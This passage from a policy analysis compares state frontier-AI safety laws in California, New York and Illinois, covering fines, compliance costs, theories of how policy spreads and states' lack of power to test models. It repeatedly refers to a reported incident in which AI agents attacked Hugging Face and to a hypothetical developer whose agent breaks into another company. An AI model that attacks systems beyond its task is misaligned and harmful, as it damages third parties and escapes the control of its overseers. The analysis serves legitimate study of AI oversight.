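The fines are small for the leading laboratories. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November. A $1 million penalty for a first violation is about 0.006% of that, or roughly eight minutes of revenue.

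A penalty could still hurt a company in other ways. A court case would expose internal records, and a listed company would have to explain the case to investors. But these harms depend on someone discovering the violation, and a larger fine would do more to deter a company that expected to get away with it.

### What it costs to follow different rules

Suppose Alder already complies with SB 53. New York and Illinois would add these tasks:

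- describing in more detail how it handles each risk in its framework, for New York
- reporting incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days
- registering every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and paying a share of each state's administrative costs
- publishing the summaries of its risk assessments in a machine-readable format, for Illinois
- hiring an auditor every year from 2028, for Illinois

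Alder can reuse almost everything else. If the extra work, apart from the audit, took ten people at an assumed $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, or 0.15% of revenue. The audit might cost more, and no developer has yet had to buy one under a state law. Cities can add little to these costs, because California overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

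Law firms that advise AI companies also think that one compliance programme can serve several states. Cooley calls a "harmonized compliance approach" feasible for California and New York, and Morrison Foerster says that New York's amendments could ease "some multistate compliance challenges". Neither firm estimates the savings in dollars. Both sell compliance advice and so have a reason to emphasise differences between the laws, which makes their finding of so much overlap more credible.

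Companies and trade groups have complained about the burden of state rules, but these are statements by interested parties and not measurements of cost.

Most of the large estimates of what a patchwork of state laws would cost concern subjects other than frontier AI. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from large technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, counting only laws from outside their home states. That figure covers millions of companies that handle personal data, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of three similar laws that apply to a handful of developers.

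Differing rules are a much bigger problem outside frontier safety. Employers in Denver and Los Angeles might both use Alder's model to rank job applicants. Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions cover different tools and let applicants demand different things, so Alder might have to document its model's limitations for the Denver employer while the Los Angeles employer lets applicants opt out. If Alder also sells an image generator, it has to consider Minnesota's law on fake nude pictures.

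Those laws use different definitions and protect people from different harms, so Alder cannot comply with them all through one document. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is much stronger against them than against the frontier laws.

The frontier laws could diverge later. California may widen its definition of an incident in 2027, and New York's DIGIT can write its own rules. CSIS compared pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow the same general pattern. Michigan's would require outside audits, while Massachusetts's would only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. If several states each required a different auditor or audit method, the cost would rise quickly. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits.

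### Three theories of how state policy spreads

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying a policy without risk to the rest of the country. If American states work this way, other states should watch the results and copy what succeeds.

New York and Illinois both adopted California's text before California had published a summary of incidents. Pritzker signed the Illinois act two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so all three states had settled on the same definition of an incident before the most important test of that definition.

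States have learned which bills can pass and may now be starting to learn which ones work. CSIS concluded from laws and bills up to June 2026 that the kill switch had "lost traction", but California's administration proposed one in November, after the break-in, along with a wider version of the definition that had failed to cover the attack. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide "real-world evidence" for federal policy. That seems realistic if the state publishes enough for others to judge the results. Brandeis's condition about risk is harder to meet, because a dangerous model developed under one state's weak rules can harm people anywhere.

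Under a different theory, one large state can set the standard for the whole country. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's car emissions rules. Companies do not want to give up the California market, and often find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than several. Other governments may then copy the rules, since companies already follow them.

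This theory better explains why the text spread. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill before SB 53 became law, but the governor replaced it with California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois became the third state to use "the same core regulatory template". Developers also have good reason to follow one set of rules everywhere, because they publish their safety frameworks on public websites.

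But Vogel was describing how standards rise, and New York weakened its standards in several respects, including by dropping its ban on dangerous releases to match California. Federal law also forces uniformity in car emissions standards by letting other states adopt California's standards but not write a third set. No such rule limits AI laws, so New York and Illinois could add their own requirements.

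Although California had the most influence over the text of these laws, developers will probably follow a standard that combines the strictest parts of each. After January 2027, a company with an incident to report in all three states will need its facts ready within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, so California's 15-day deadline will rarely matter. From 2028, the Illinois audit will test promises that the company makes to everyone, not only to people in Illinois.

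The third, pessimistic theory is that states compete for companies by loosening their rules, often called a race to the bottom. Some of the evidence fits this theory. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and New York then adopted the weaker text. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California.

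Lobbying is a better explanation than competition between states. The same companies and trade groups argued against strict rules in each capital, and they could do that even if no state wanted to attract business from another. Competition also requires that a company gain something by moving, and Alder would gain little because most of its duties depend on where people can use its models, not where its offices are.

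The later laws were also stricter in some ways, with shorter deadlines, higher fines for repeat violations and, in Illinois, audits. Not every company kept pressing for looser rules. OpenAI asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It did so after a serious public failure, so the request may not show what the company would prefer in a normal year.

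Competition between states could become more important if they begin to regulate development itself. New York's scope clause already gives developers a small reason to test unreleased models elsewhere. A California cap on automated AI research would give them a much larger reason to move work out of state, because a company might be able to do that research in Texas and still sell the finished model in California. To prevent this, California would have to apply the cap to any company that sells models there, and defend that choice in court.

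What legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts do in 2027 will help test these theories. If they wait for California's first incident summary and then change their bills, the laboratory theory will look stronger. If they copy the existing text regardless, the influence of a large state will remain the better explanation. If they weaken the bills to attract AI companies, that would support the pessimistic theory, though it would be hard to rule out ordinary lobbying as the cause.

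### What the states lack

None of the three laws gives officials the right to test a model. If Alder reported its incident, officials would receive a short statement written by Alder. To check it, they would need the agent's logs, a secure copy of the model or access to it, a lot of computing power and people who know how to run the tests. CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in SB 53, could eventually provide some of the computing power, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it.

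The Hugging Face investigation showed that depending on a company's cooperation can limit what officials learn. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its agents' behaviour only from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They still uncovered important facts, but the state needed that assessment.

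States can hire experts, though it is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues wrote a paper on SB 53, and one of them has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another went to Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers went to OpenAI. States will often lose experts to companies that pay more, though developers' fees will help New York and Illinois.

The federal government has more access to AI models than the states do. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. These agreements are voluntary and don't give federal officials a right to test, but no state law provides anything equivalent.

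Federal evaluators can also use classified information, including the facts about weapon design needed to judge whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon would work. Some state officials hold security clearances, mainly to receive warnings about terrorism and cyberattacks, but a clearance does not entitle them to see nuclear secrets. A state could therefore confirm that Alder had run the weapons evaluation it promised but be unable to tell whether the evaluation was any good.

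National security work is partly outside the state laws as well, because all three exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If Alder built a hacking model for the Pentagon, some of the model's most dangerous uses could therefore fall outside California's rules.

States have the least power over foreign developers. As written, the laws apply to a Chinese company whose frontier models people in California or Illinois can use. But if the company has no American offices or assets, an attorney general might win a judgment and never collect the money. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has revenue of $500 million or less would not face the main penalties in any case. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that developers overseas had built many of the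 models that anyone can already download and modify, and no state can recall those copies.

Only the federal government can negotiate with China, impose sanctions or control exports. In June 2026 it ordered that non-US citizens lose access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. No governor could issue such an order nationwide, and a state that tried to set its own policy towards foreign laboratories would probably lose in court.

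States can make up for some of these weaknesses by sharing what they learn. New York may send incident reports to any government body. California and Illinois may send them to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, but neither law clearly allows sending them to another state. All three states could therefore send reports to federal experts with the clearances and equipment to investigate them. In Alder's original case there would be no report to send, so those experts would have to learn about the break-in from Alder or the company its agent attacked.
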